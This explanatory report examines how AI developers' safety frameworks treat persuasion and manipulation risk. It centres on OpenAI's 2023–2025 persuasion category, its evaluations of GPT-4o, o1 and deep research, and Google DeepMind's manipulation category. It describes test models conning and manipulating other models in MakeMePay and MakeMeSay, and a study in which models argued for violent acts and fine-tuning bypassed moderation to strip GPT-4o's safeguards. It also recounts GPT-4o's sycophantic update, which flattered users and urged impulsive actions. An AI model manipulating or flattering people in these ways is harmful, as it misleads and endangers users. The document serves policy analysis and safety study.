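# Persuasion as a Catastrophic Risk Category in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

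## What it means for a safety framework to track a risk

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Most of these risks are physical or technical, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided. For about sixteen months, OpenAI's framework also included persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", to its own framework.

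Three companies published detailed frameworks before most others did: Anthropic (its Responsible Scaling Policy), Google DeepMind (its Frontier Safety Framework) and OpenAI (its Preparedness Framework). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compared them as they stood in November 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) gives four examples of abilities that the companies test for: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research and autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running). Persuasion is not among them, although OpenAI was tracking it at the time. Other companies, including Meta, have since published frameworks, partly because sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one.

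### The working parts

Safety frameworks have much the same parts from company to company. OpenAI's is a useful example because it has at different times included and excluded persuasion. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls each one a Tracked Category, meaning that OpenAI evaluates every covered model in that area before release. The biological and chemical category shows how the parts fit together.

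Tracking a risk starts with a threat model, which describes who would cause a harm, what the AI model would contribute, and what would happen as a result. The concern in OpenAI's biological threat model is that an AI model would give terrorists without state backing the expertise they lack, making attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

The threat model identifies the ability the company should look for, and a capability threshold sets how much of that ability is too much. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category. "High" is for abilities that significantly increase an existing risk, and "Critical" is for abilities that open an unprecedented new route to severe harm. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts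 only "counterfactual" help, which it measures against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 does not reach the threshold.

OpenAI then tests its models, starting with automated tests that it can easily repeat on each new one. It decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include practical matters such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. If the automated results are inconclusive, OpenAI can order a "deep dive," which may involve sessions with outside experts or studies in a real laboratory. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings available, because a determined attacker would look for ways around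 the refusals. Even so, OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model might do when others use it.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the company needs safeguards. OpenAI describes three kinds of claim it might try to establish about its safeguards against malicious users: that the model refuses dangerous requests and users cannot trick it into complying, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. In each case the model still has the dangerous ability, and the safeguards are meant to keep malicious users from using it.

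At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and a report on the safeguards, then recommends for or against release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its recommendations, and can decide without it. A committee of the board of directors can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In practice, then, the framework's requirements are rules that a few people inside the company have agreed to impose on themselves.

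Finally, the company publishes its findings, usually in a system card, the report that a developer issues alongside a new model. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category, its reasons for releasing the model and, if the model is past the High threshold, a description of the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information.

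If biological tests place a new model below High, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action, and OpenAI can release the model as far as this category is concerned. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The company must also protect the model to a higher security standard, because someone who stole it could strip out the refusals. If the model has reached Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

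A company that tracks a risk has to test for it, and the result can stop a launch. Without tracking a danger, a company can still study it, write rules against it and ban users who cause it, but it can do all of that without delaying a product. OpenAI also keeps an intermediate list of Research Categories, for which it develops tests and threat models but has not yet set thresholds that could stop a launch. It added nuclear and radiological weapons to that list in 2025, but not persuasion.

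### How severe, and how binding

The frameworks are meant for disasters. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get the attention they warrant, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A risk below the threshold can therefore still be serious. Severity is only one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI will track it.

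The harm thresholds differ between documents, even within one company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its threshold is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. Whether OpenAI covers manipulation also depends on the document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risk categories because it is subject to legal duties that the Preparedness Framework is not, though OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and has set no detailed levels for it.

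Apart from such laws, the promises are largely voluntary. The voluntary Seoul commitments were demanding on paper. METR records that the signatories undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them. OpenAI calls its framework a living document and has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It says it would announce any such adjustment and make it only if the overall risk did not meaningfully rise and its own safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's.

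Whether a published safety promise can bind a company in some other way is now partly a question for the courts. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive. The case grew out of a cybersecurity incident, not persuasion.

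### Persuasion, manipulation and misuse

Arguments about this category go wrong quickly when people use its words loosely, and five of them need fixing.

*Persuasion* is changing people's beliefs or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. For example, a chatbot persuades a smoker when it uses accurate information about lung disease to talk them into seeing a doctor.

*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. If the chatbot invents a frightening diagnosis to sell the same smoker a useless supplement, it has manipulated them. OpenAI's old category was named for persuasion and Google DeepMind's is named for the narrower concept of manipulation, so a developer could consistently reject the first and accept the second.

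An *influence operation* is an organised, usually covert, campaign to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts. For example, a contractor might run three hundred social media accounts posing as townspeople who oppose a new port. Such a campaign may contain little that is false apart from the speakers' identities, and it may persuade few people. Its existence shows only that somebody tried to change opinion.

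*Propensity* is how often a model does something in ordinary use, as opposed to whether it can do it when pushed. A model that can write an effective guilt trip on request, but almost never guilt-trips a user who says goodbye, has the ability but a low propensity. The thresholds for OpenAI's Tracked Categories concern ability, which is why the company tests a version that seldom refuses. This makes sense for biological weapons, where the risk depends on what an attacker could get out of the model. It is less clearly right for persuasion, because a model that talks with millions of people might do harm through its ordinary behavior, even without an attacker.

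*Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool, such as a fraudster who has a model write messages to trick pensioners out of their savings. If the model instead deceived the pensioners for a purpose that neither its user nor its developer had given it, the problem would lie in the model, and a rule against fraudulent customers would not help.

### The decision, and four dates

Anyone writing or judging a safety framework has to decide whether the developer should track persuasion, meaning that a test result can hold back a release. If so, they also have to decide what the developer should test (the model's ability, its ordinary behaviour, or what people do with it) and what level is too high. If not, something else has to deal with the harm, and the developer should be able to say what that is and why it is enough. The two developers whose choices people cite most often have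 given different answers, and one of them has changed its position.

- **18 December 2023.** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework, with persuasion among the tracked categories and graded, like the others, from low to critical. The exact date comes from AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies.
- **15 April 2025.** OpenAI issues the second version and removes persuasion, on the ground that its risks do not fit the new criteria. It says that it will handle them through rules on how people may use its products and through investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change for *Fortune* under a headline saying that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.
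- **September 2025.** Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework and gives it a critical capability level, which is the company's name for a capability threshold. The framework's earlier analyses had covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.
- **18 August 2026.** OpenAI announces that it will change its framework again. The press, including Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), called this a rewrite; the company's own phrase, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that it "will evolve" the document. Two events prompted it. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing, and an unreleased model called Astra appeared to be near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave no date for the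 new version, and on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still applying the existing thresholds. The August announcement is about monitoring, alignment and security during training, and does not mention persuasion.

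## OpenAI's persuasion category from 2023 to 2025

### Where the category came from

Researchers had listed persuasion among the dangerous abilities of AI models before OpenAI made it a risk category. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) named nine abilities that developers should test for, including hacking, acquiring weapons, and "persuasion and manipulation". This last ability covered shaping people's beliefs in conversation or on social media, even towards false ones, and getting people to do things they otherwise would not, including unethical acts. Deception was a separate entry, as was political strategy, meaning the planning needed to gain and use political influence. Ten of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The two companies later made opposite decisions about tracking persuasion.

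Shevlane and colleagues called a risk extreme if it could cost tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or if it could badly disrupt the social and political order. Their examples of disruption included war between states and a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. Persuasion fits the criterion about political order. OpenAI's definition of catastrophic risk, published that December, covered only hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. A model that could swing an election might therefore qualify as an extreme risk for Shevlane and colleagues, but it would meet OpenAI's definition only if the swung election could lead to harm or losses on that scale.

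They also set aside "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Persuasion is partly a structural risk. A tester can measure how convincing a model's essays are, but whether a million such essays damage a democracy depends on who reads them and what else those people read.

In October 2023, shortly before the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry, to assess catastrophic risks. (The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*.) The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, listed "individualized persuasion" first among the risks, ahead of cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction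 and autonomous replication. In a statement posted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Madry also named "individualized persuasion" as one of four priority areas of catastrophic risk. In its update for the UK summit, though, OpenAI shortened the name to "persuasion" and kept it that way. The change is significant because "individualized" had distinguished messages that a model tailors to one person from persuasive writing for a general audience, such as a newspaper column.

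The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, gave no evidence for this ordering. If Altman was right, a developer that waited for a certain level of general intelligence before testing for persuasion could test too late. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argued that events had proved him right. However, the danger it described was chatbot companies building a business on "understanding" their users, which is different from a model that wins arguments.

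OpenAI had some evidence that outsiders shared its worry about persuasion. It ran a contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, offering $25,000 in API credits to up to ten winners. OpenAI reported that roughly 70% of entrants emphasised that its models could help malicious people persuade others, with scenarios of online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. None of the nine winning entries it listed is about political persuasion; the closest concerns finding targets for blackmail and scams. OpenAI wanted less obvious risks and graded entries partly on uniqueness, which may explain the absence.

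### Four levels, from a poor article to almost anyone

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined the persuasion category as the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, with model-generated content. The content could be static, like an article, or interactive, like a conversation. OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) in this category, so the category covered much of what Shevlane and colleagues had listed separately.

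OpenAI assessed persuasion risk by the level of human persuasive content a model could "commoditize", or make cheap to produce in bulk, whereas it assessed biological weapons risk by what a model would help a person do. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort. OpenAI's examples were a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner and a highly polished podcast. A model could make all content up to its own level of ability cost almost nothing to produce.

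On this reasoning, a model can be dangerous even if it is no more persuasive than people. To take an invented example, if a campaign pays canvassers $5 per doorstep conversation and one conversation in a hundred changes a vote, $10,000 pays for 2,000 conversations and changes 20 votes. If a model is exactly as persuasive but costs one cent per conversation, the same money pays for a million conversations and changes 10,000 votes. However, the yardstick leaves out the cost of finding a million people who are willing to talk, which may be no lower than before.

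OpenAI divided the scale into four levels:

| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | OpenAI's reason for drawing the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact, so making them free changes almost nothing. |
| Medium | Typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | The model would significantly help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams, much as if someone had hired a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. |
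| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes. |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Whoever held it could use it to control whole countries, get hold of secrets and subvert democratic politics. |

Researchers could find examples of what the Low and Medium levels described and show them to people, but they could not do this for High. That level required a model to be "empirically comparable" to a country-wide change agent, a term OpenAI did not define but which probably meant a national politician or the leader of a mass movement. OpenAI also did not explain how anyone would make the comparison. National leaders persuade partly through office, fame and organised followers, which a test of a model's writing would not capture.

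The gap between Medium and High is therefore very large. On a literal reading, a model could write better columns than every professional columnist in a country and still be rated Medium, because it would not be a country-wide change agent. This matters for the ratings that OpenAI later gave, because models could improve a lot without changing level.

The Critical level is hard to test for a different reason. "Almost anyone" sets the bar near the whole population. A direct test would also have to persuade people to act against their own interests, so a successful test would harm its participants. Any realistic test would have to use a milder substitute, and someone would then have to argue that success on the substitute implied success on the actual task. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative in every category and expected to refine them.

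### What each level required

OpenAI planned to give every model two scores in each category, a pre-mitigation score without safeguards and a post-mitigation score with them. For the pre-mitigation score, it would look for the worst case it knew how to produce, including with versions of the model specially trained for the misuse in question. It would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic advance.

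The two scores had different consequences:

- OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or below.
- It could develop a model further only if its score with safeguards was High or below, with an exception for work that made the model safer.
- If the score without safeguards reached High, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the model.
- If the score without safeguards reached Critical, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

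These rules applied to persuasion exactly as they did to biological weapons. As written, they could prevent OpenAI from launching a sufficiently persuasive model and from making it more capable.

One of the framework's two worked examples concerns persuasion. In it, the Preparedness team tests a newly trained model and, in its monthly report, raises the model's persuasion score without safeguards to High. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI then cannot release the model until safeguards lower the score to Medium, and it must protect the model from theft by relevant groups, probably including foreign disinformation groups. The Preparedness team consults other teams and proposes safeguards, and the advisory group agrees to them. OpenAI's leadership approves the plan, and the board, which has received all the documents, does not overrule it.

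The team then keeps testing the model with and without safeguards for the rest of its development. It stays at High without them and at Medium with them. An outside auditor confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model.

OpenAI's example does not identify the safeguards that lowered the model's rating from High to Medium, and it is hard to think what they would be. The general safeguards OpenAI listed elsewhere were refusing requests, limiting access to trusted users, removing material from the training data, and alerting distribution partners. Refusal makes sense for biological weapons, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for help making them. But people ask for help with persuasion all the time, for cover letters, charity appeals, school debates and advertisements. A model that refused all these requests would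 be useless for ordinary writing, and one that refused only the harmful ones would need information about how the writer intended to use the text. Limiting access to trusted users would probably work, and OpenAI mentioned this as a way to satisfy the release rule, but the model would no longer be a general product.

The framework also contained a mock scorecard, with the letter X in place of every percentage, to give an idea of the tests that OpenAI intended to run. In it, the imaginary model scores Medium for persuasion without safeguards and Low with them, because the safeguards have somehow reduced its persuasive effect to that of a low-quality article. The sample tests include:

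- comparing political articles by the model with articles by people, to see which shift readers' opinions more;
- having people talk over a long period with a digital "friend" that is either a model or a human, and measuring the change in their political beliefs;
- counting how many people donate to charity, or install a browser extension, after reading the model's content;
- checking how many users turn to the model for political persuasion, and whether any election campaign relies on it.

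Others would have tested whether the model could deceive or persuade OpenAI's own employees. Nearly all of these measure what real people do or believe, but OpenAI's published tests moved away from that over the next fourteen months.

### GPT-4o: human volunteers and a borderline Medium

In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech as well as text. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of the model's text and voice separately on survey participants, against thresholds it had registered in advance.

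To test text, OpenAI asked participants for their opinions on selected political topics after they had read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI material was not more persuasive overall, but it was in three of the twelve comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that text had "marginally" crossed into Medium. That level required only parity with typical human writing, so a model could reach it without beating professionals overall. Still, three of twelve comparisons is weak evidence for the rating.

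The voice study was more careful. Over 3,800 people took part, all in US states where forecasters regarded the Senate race as safe, presumably so that the experiment could not affect a close election. Participants either listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the voice, and OpenAI measured how much their preference between hypothetical parties changed. The AI clips moved opinion 78% as far as the human clips did, and the AI conversations moved it 65% as far as the human conversations. In a follow-up survey a week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, so almost nothing had lasted. At the end of the study, participants heard clips arguing the opposite side, to undo any influence it might have had. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice Low.

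The Low rating for voice is a little surprising. Outside testers had worried that false information would be more persuasive when GPT-4o spoke it aloud than when it wrote it, especially if the voice sounded emotional. OpenAI cited the Low rating in response, but its study compared GPT-4o's voice with human voices, not with GPT-4o's text. The study also could not show the effects of talking to the same voice for months. OpenAI had noticed test users expressing shared bonds with the model, including one who told it "This is our last day together". It discussed these bonds as emotional reliance, in a part of the system card on wider social effects, and did not count them toward the persuasion rating.

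GPT-4o scored Medium in persuasion and Low in cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI set each model's overall risk rating at its highest category score, so GPT-4o was rated Medium overall.

### o1 and the Reddit test

OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its o1 reasoning models using posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Posters award a "delta" to replies that do so, even partly. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human graders saw a post with one reply, from a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 such scores for deep research.

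OpenAI reported the result as a percentile. If *M* is the grade of a randomly chosen reply by the model and *H* the grade of a randomly chosen human reply, the percentile is

percentile = P(*M* > *H*),

the probability that the model's reply gets the higher grade. If the model is at the 80th percentile, its reply wins about 80 times in 100 such draws. The number does not measure how much more persuasive the model is. If nearly all human replies earned a grade close to 3 and nearly all the model's replies earned one slightly above it, the model would score a very high percentile on the strength of a tiny difference.

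Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o and o1 both ranked within about the 70th to 80th percentile of humans for persuasiveness. It also notes that Reddit's users don't represent the general public, since a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 71% were male and the vast majority were white and under 29. The choice of forum adds another bias, because its members have volunteered to hear opposing views, unlike most people a propagandist wants to reach.

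Press coverage sometimes turned these percentiles into stronger claims. *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit* treats the figure as a share of Reddit's users, but OpenAI compared individual replies. The human replies had already proved persuasive, so they were probably a higher baseline than an average user's. However, the graders judged how persuasive a reply seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds.

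### Deep research: Medium in everything

Deep research is a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes long reports on what it finds. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing deep research*, 2025) and published its system card on 25 February. The card contains OpenAI's fullest account of its persuasion tests.

On the Reddit test, deep research and the other models that OpenAI compared scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI regarded a score above the 95th percentile as far better than human, and no model had scored that high.

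In MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the victim. The victim has just received an imaginary $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. The con artist tries to manipulate the victim into handing some over. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often the con artist got a payment and how much of the available money it took. Deep research got a payment in 36% of its conversations.

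In MakeMeSay, the model receives a codeword, such as "crate" or "exhausted", and tries to get GPT-4o to say it without arousing suspicion. The model loses if GPT-4o never says the word, and it breaks the rules if it says the word first. After the conversation, GPT-4o learns what the game was and tries to guess the codeword, and the model also loses if the guess is correct. Deep research won 24% of its games, a smaller share than GPT-4o won as the manipulator. The best manipulator was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, which won 62%.

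Neither game targets a person, and the published results include no human baseline for either. The 36% score depends as much on how gullible GPT-4o is as on how manipulative deep research is. It also cannot be placed on the 2023 scale, which OpenAI defined by comparison with human persuaders. OpenAI labelled both games "contextual", which suggests that it treated them as background to the rating.

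The results for GPT-4o, o1 and deep research, with the human comparison where there was one, were as follows:

| Model | Test | Result | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (text) | Opinions on political topics | More persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons, not overall | Articles by professional writers |
| GPT-4o (voice) | Preference between hypothetical parties | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations | Human clips and conversations |
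| GPT-4o and o1 | ChangeMyView | About 70th to 80th percentile | Persuasive replies from the forum |
| Deep research | ChangeMyView | 80th to 90th percentile | Persuasive replies from the forum |
| Deep research | MakeMePay | Payment in 36% of conversations | None; GPT-4o was the victim |
| Deep research | MakeMeSay | Won 24% of games | None; GPT-4o was the target |

Two days after the deep research card, OpenAI published one for GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with its existing models.

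Later models have long since overtaken the ones in the table, but the disagreement between the tests is still useful. Deep research did very well at written argument and poorly at MakeMeSay. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares eight ways to measure persuasion, shows the same pattern in much newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranks in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. This may be partly because models decline to manipulate. When the researchers scored one of the manipulation tests only on attempts where the model argued as asked, that test's ranking of the models agreed with those from the tests of rational persuasion. A single persuasion rating, like OpenAI's, has to average over these differences between tests or ignore them.

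### Cost, and the API that never was a test case

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for persuasion, but argued that the product was poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, it needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI tightly limited how often each customer could use it. Somebody running a large campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

This is a sensible point, and it undermines the 2023 scale. OpenAI had built its levels on the assumption that once a model could produce content of a given quality, producing it would cost almost nothing. This model had the ability but was expensive to run. OpenAI rated it on ability alone and mentioned the expense only as a reason not to worry about the rating. Ability alone can also understate the risk, since a mediocre model that costs nothing to run might be more useful to a propagandist than a brilliant one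 that takes ten minutes to write each essay.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, because the real risk also depends on how content is personalised, how widely it is distributed and how people encounter it over time. The influence operations it had caught on its platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. None of the tests in the card measured those things, although the 2023 mock scorecard had proposed to do so through long conversations between people and a digital friend.

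Around the same time, OpenAI was not offering deep research in its API, and the system card as first published appeared to link that decision to the company's study of persuasion. A story spread that persuasion risk was the reason. TechCrunch corrected its article, *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*, after OpenAI said that it had worded the card incorrectly, that its persuasion work was separate from its API decision, and that it had revised the text. The persuasion section of the card on OpenAI's website does not mention the API.

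OpenAI's 2023 rules allowed a model rated Medium into the API, so the episode is not an example of the persuasion category holding back a product. Either persuasion had nothing to do with the decision, as OpenAI said in its correction, or the original wording was closer to the truth and OpenAI was more cautious than its rules required. The original wording was believable because OpenAI thought deep research's slowness and tight usage limits made it poorly suited to propaganda, and API access would let customers automate it and run it in bulk. OpenAI later opened the API to deep research versions of two of its models, as The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reported.

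### What a Medium rating changed

A Medium rating imposed no duties on OpenAI, which could still release the model and continue developing it. Extra security requirements began at High. Persuasion alone raised GPT-4o's overall score from Low to Medium, but this did not affect whether OpenAI could release it. Deep research scored Medium in all four categories, so its overall score would have been the same without the persuasion test.

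OpenAI responded to its reasoning models' growing abilities and Medium ratings by training them to refuse certain political persuasion tasks. It also set up monitoring for persuasion risks and investigated suspected influence operations, extremism and improper political activity on its platform. OpenAI chose these measures itself, and the framework did not make release conditional on them.

The safeguards also left the test scores unchanged. In the mock scorecard, safeguards had lowered a model from Medium to Low. But OpenAI reported that deep research did not refuse any of its three persuasion tests, so OpenAI did not plot separate results for the version without safeguards. The safeguards looked for people abusing the model and did not change its ability to persuade. When OpenAI removed the category and said it would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations, it was largely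 describing what it already did.

The persuasion category never stopped a release, but that does not mean it was pointless, since the weapons category had not stopped the release of GPT-4o or deep research either. In the deep research system card, however, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It expected them to cross the High threshold in the near future and was strengthening its safeguards in preparation. It could make that forecast because it knew roughly what High would look like and had tests that approached it. It made no such forecast for persuasion, and with High defined as a country-wide change agent, it is not clear what evidence would have supported one.

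The category gave OpenAI a standing reason to test each major model's persuasiveness, commit to a rating and publish the results for outsiders to criticise. These included unflattering results, such as the three comparisons in which GPT-4o beat professional writers. Some of the criticisms above are possible only because OpenAI described its methods in detail. On 15 April 2025, seven weeks after the deep research system card, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

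## Deciding what to assess: model capability, model behaviour or human misuse

"Persuasion risk" can mean how well a model persuades people when asked to, how it affects people's beliefs when nobody has asked it to persuade them, or what people use it for. The tests behind OpenAI's ratings measured the first. The harm has a different cause in each case, so a test or safeguard that suits one may do nothing about the others.

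### One cancelled operation, three causes

In a hypothetical case, a doctor has recommended surgery for a patient's treatable cancer, and the patient talks it over with a chatbot for an hour. After the chatbot dwells on the side effects, tells her that she knows her own body best, and mentions a diet that some people prefer, she cancels the operation.

Suppose a health insurer runs a chatbot and has given it a hidden instruction to steer patients away from expensive surgery. The insurer has the motive and relies on the model's skill to persuade patients. The developer cannot know in advance who will write such instructions, but it can assess the model's *capability* by testing how well it would carry them out.

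The chatbot may also have acted without instructions. The developer trained it partly on users' ratings, users gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, and this patient was frightened and hoped to hear that she could wait. This concerns the model's *behaviour*, or propensity. The model needed hardly any persuasive skill, because the patient was already leaning towards cancelling. A test of how far a model can move people towards opinions they do not hold would miss the problem.

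If a fraudster runs the chatbot instead, the question is about *misuse*. He has built a website for a fake clinic, presented the chatbot as a nurse, and put the diet on sale as a cure. He found the patient and takes her money. The model does not have to be very persuasive, because each conversation costs him almost nothing and he can profit if one visitor in a thousand pays.

The categories overlap, since the insurer is also misusing the model and the fraudster also relies on its persuasive skill. But an assessor trying to prevent the insurer's misuse would start by testing how well the model persuades when instructed to, while one trying to stop the fraudster would start with his account.

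| | Capability | Behaviour | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what causes the harm** | Whoever gives the instruction, using the model's skill | The model's training, though nobody may have intended the result | A person with a harmful plan |
| **What would detect it** | Telling a version that rarely refuses to change volunteers' minds, and comparing them with a control group | Checking what the model does in ordinary conversations where nobody has asked it to persuade | Looking for suspicious patterns in accounts and following up reports from outside |
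| **Which safeguard fits** | Refusals, restricted access and protection against theft of the model | Retraining the model, changing its default instructions or withdrawing an update | Monitoring, identity checks and bans |
| **What a false reassurance looks like** | The model did badly because the testers prompted it poorly or it refused | Users rate the conversations highly | The developer has banned few accounts |

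Capability tests can also mislead when they use a safe substitute for the real decision. Google DeepMind reported in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that AI was least effective at manipulating people on health topics. The health experiments tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. That was a responsible choice, but a weak effect on supplement preferences is limited evidence that AI would be as weak at manipulating a frightened patient deciding on surgery.

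### Models that refuse to help with a crime but will argue for it

A model's skill at persuasion does not determine whether it will try to persuade people when asked. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested this willingness by counting attempts to persuade, whether or not they worked. They reasoned that an argument that fails with one listener may succeed with another, and that ethics limits what researchers can test on real people when the topic is, for example, joining a terrorist group.

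Kowal and colleagues instruct one model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who initially rates their belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. The two talk for three rounds, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The researchers wrote 100 topics in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone would call harmful. The last category covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture.

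Every model tried to persuade on all the harmless topics. On plainly harmful topics, such as trafficking and torture, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on these topics in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so on 59 topics out of 100.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to help them commit the act themselves, rather than to persuade someone else to commit it, and it refused every time. A developer that tested only direct requests for help would therefore have recorded a 100% refusal rate for a model that, more often than not, agreed to encourage someone else to do the same thing.

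To check the judge model's decisions about what counts as an attempt, three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand. Their majority view matched the judge's in 84% of cases. The finding also held when other models replaced the judge and the simulated user, though GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics varied between 56% and 74%.

Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, using a method that bypassed the moderation on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Attempts to argue for mass murder rose from 48% to 93%, and refusals fell from 38% to 2%. A refusal rate is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the original model could already write these arguments and its training had only made it less likely to do so.

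The researchers describe what they measured as propensity, but it is narrower than propensity in the sense used here, because they told every persuader model to persuade. The study shows how well refusals hold when somebody asks for harmful persuasion, and so how much help a model would give a propagandist. It cannot show how often a model would try to persuade an ordinary user in this way without being told to. Kowal and colleagues make a similar point about their topics on human control, noting that a model that complies with an explicit request poses a different danger from one that covertly pursues the same end.

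### GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody had asked for

On 24 April 2025, nine days after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it sought users' approval at the expense of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

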